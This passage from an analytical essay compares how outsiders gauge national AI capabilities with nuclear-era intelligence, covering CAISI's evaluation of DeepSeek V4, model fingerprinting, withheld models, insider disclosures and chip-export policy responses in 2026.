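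The official declined to say where the information came from, so at the time others could judge the claim only by guessing how good the source was. The weights now support the claim about the chips, but they provide no evidence about Inner Mongolia, and DeepSeek evidently did not remove every trace of the chips. The official's record resembles that of the informants of early 1972, who were probably right that India was discussing a test but wrong about when. The AI forecast was off by about two months and the Indian one by more than two years, but two months is most of the time it takes to train such a model.

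The whole industry was waiting for DeepSeek's V4, unlike in January 2025, when DeepSeek took it by surprise. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* described the preparations. When V4 arrived, "global markets shrugged", according to Thorbecke's *DeepSeek's V4 Model Shows Widening Gap with US Frontier AI*. One surprise was enough to make people watch DeepSeek, but they may not be watching the next unfamiliar laboratory.

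### How far behind

Outsiders can measure a model once its developer releases it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that evaluates AI, tested V4 in April 2026 and concluded that it trailed the best American models by about eight months (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI estimated the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together, treating the models like students sitting an exam. It used 16 sets of questions and 35 models, and gave equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 10 to 16 times V4's odds. To express V4's lag in months, CAISI looked for an older American model with about the same ability and found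 GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The tests DeepSeek chose show a lag of only about two months. CAISI's figure is the better guide, because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some private ones, which a developer cannot train on. The result still depends on the subjects tested. V4 was within a few points of GPT-5.5 on school mathematics competitions, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78. A state that cared only about one subject could be much closer to the frontier than the average suggests, or further away.

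Assessments of the gap between Chinese and American models differ. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* said that Chinese models "seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead", though it was considering their use as well as their capabilities. Thorbecke wrote that the gap was widening, but CAISI itself said only that the American lead was "roughly 8 months". CAISI also found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model when it came out in November 2025 but was behind the leading American models. In July 2026 CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release, and that it was also behind the American leaders.

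Outsiders can learn much more from a released model than from a nuclear test, since anyone can put the same questions to the model as often as they like. Experts still dispute the yield of India's test. But outsiders can test a model only after its release, and an eight-month lag leaves little time to respond. If a departing state trained its model in three months and released it a few months later, the other members might learn that the state was close behind them at about the time it was ready to start on its next model.

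Researchers can also trace where a released model came from, which would matter if a departing state had copied the joint laboratory's weights. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models with published weights and could distinguish pairs trained independently from pairs that shared an ancestor. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) used a model's internal responses to 250 fixed questions as a fingerprint. For five models derived from R1's answers, the true parent was always among the top two candidates. The fingerprint largely survived compression of the weights, but at the strongest compression its similarity to the original fell to between 0.82 and 0.85, barely above 0.81, the highest value found between two different models. A departing state that wanted to hide its model's origin would presumably do more than compress it.

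### Models that developers keep back

All of these methods require outside access to a model. American companies no longer routinely publish how much computing their best closed models took, and outsiders cannot look for fingerprints without the weights. Paying customers can test what a closed model does, but they cannot tell from good answers whether the developer used 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

Even developers who publish their weights often don't disclose which chips they use. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026) examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform and found that few came with details about chips. Outsiders can fill some of the gaps from job advertisements. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* cites an advertisement for an engineer who knew Nvidia's software as evidence that ByteDance still ran its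 models on Nvidia chips. Another advertisement suggested that the company was also working with other kinds of chip. A secret state programme could recruit without advertising, as India's nuclear programme did.

Developers also hold back finished models. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse 122* pointed out that when investors compared R1 with o1 in January 2025, OpenAI had already announced but not released a stronger model, o3. DeepSeek had therefore matched only OpenAI's best public model. CAISI's eight-month estimate is likewise based only on released models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

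OpenAI had commercial reasons to announce o3 early. A state that had broken with its partners might prefer to say nothing. The nuclear parallel would be Israel, which became a nuclear power without a test. Once outsiders had found the reactor at Dimona, they could watch it and estimate how much plutonium it made. A withheld model leaves no debris, and its owner can copy it to other machines at almost no cost. If the state announced a model but let nobody try it, the announcement would be about as good evidence as North Korea's 2005 statement that it had nuclear weapons.

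### What insiders have revealed

Outsiders have learned some of this from people who used to work inside. DePue's experience at OpenAI presumably helped him know where traces of the starting values might survive. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reports that in November 2026 former officials of the US Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls, alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. They were talking about their own government, though, not a foreign programme. A departing state could prosecute staff who made similar disclosures.

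AI companies are also informants of a kind. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of "distillation", training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. They can notice this because the answers come from their own systems. Canada, which supplied India's CIRUS reactor, could likewise see part of what its customer was doing. Like Canada, the companies have interests of their own, since they compete with the firms they accuse. A joint laboratory might catch a former member distilling its models, but not if the member had kept a copy of them.

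Outsiders would depend mostly on espionage to monitor a state that refuses inspection. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, includes espionage in a list of ways to monitor AI developers. Governments say little about how well it works. They have apparently published nothing on DeepSeek like the post-mortem on India's test, so it is unclear whether intelligence agencies were as surprised as investors were in January 2025.

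Officials' response to later warnings is clearer. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the Trump administration had held off putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies on a trade blacklist, although officials had flagged them as security risks. The Commerce Department feared raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *Trump’s commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*. The 1972 study of India's nuclear plans had similarly sat on Kissinger's desk while the White House attended to larger rivals. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule to close a loophole in the chip controls, nearly nine months after the official's warning about V4. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal surrounding Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as head of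 Nvidia.
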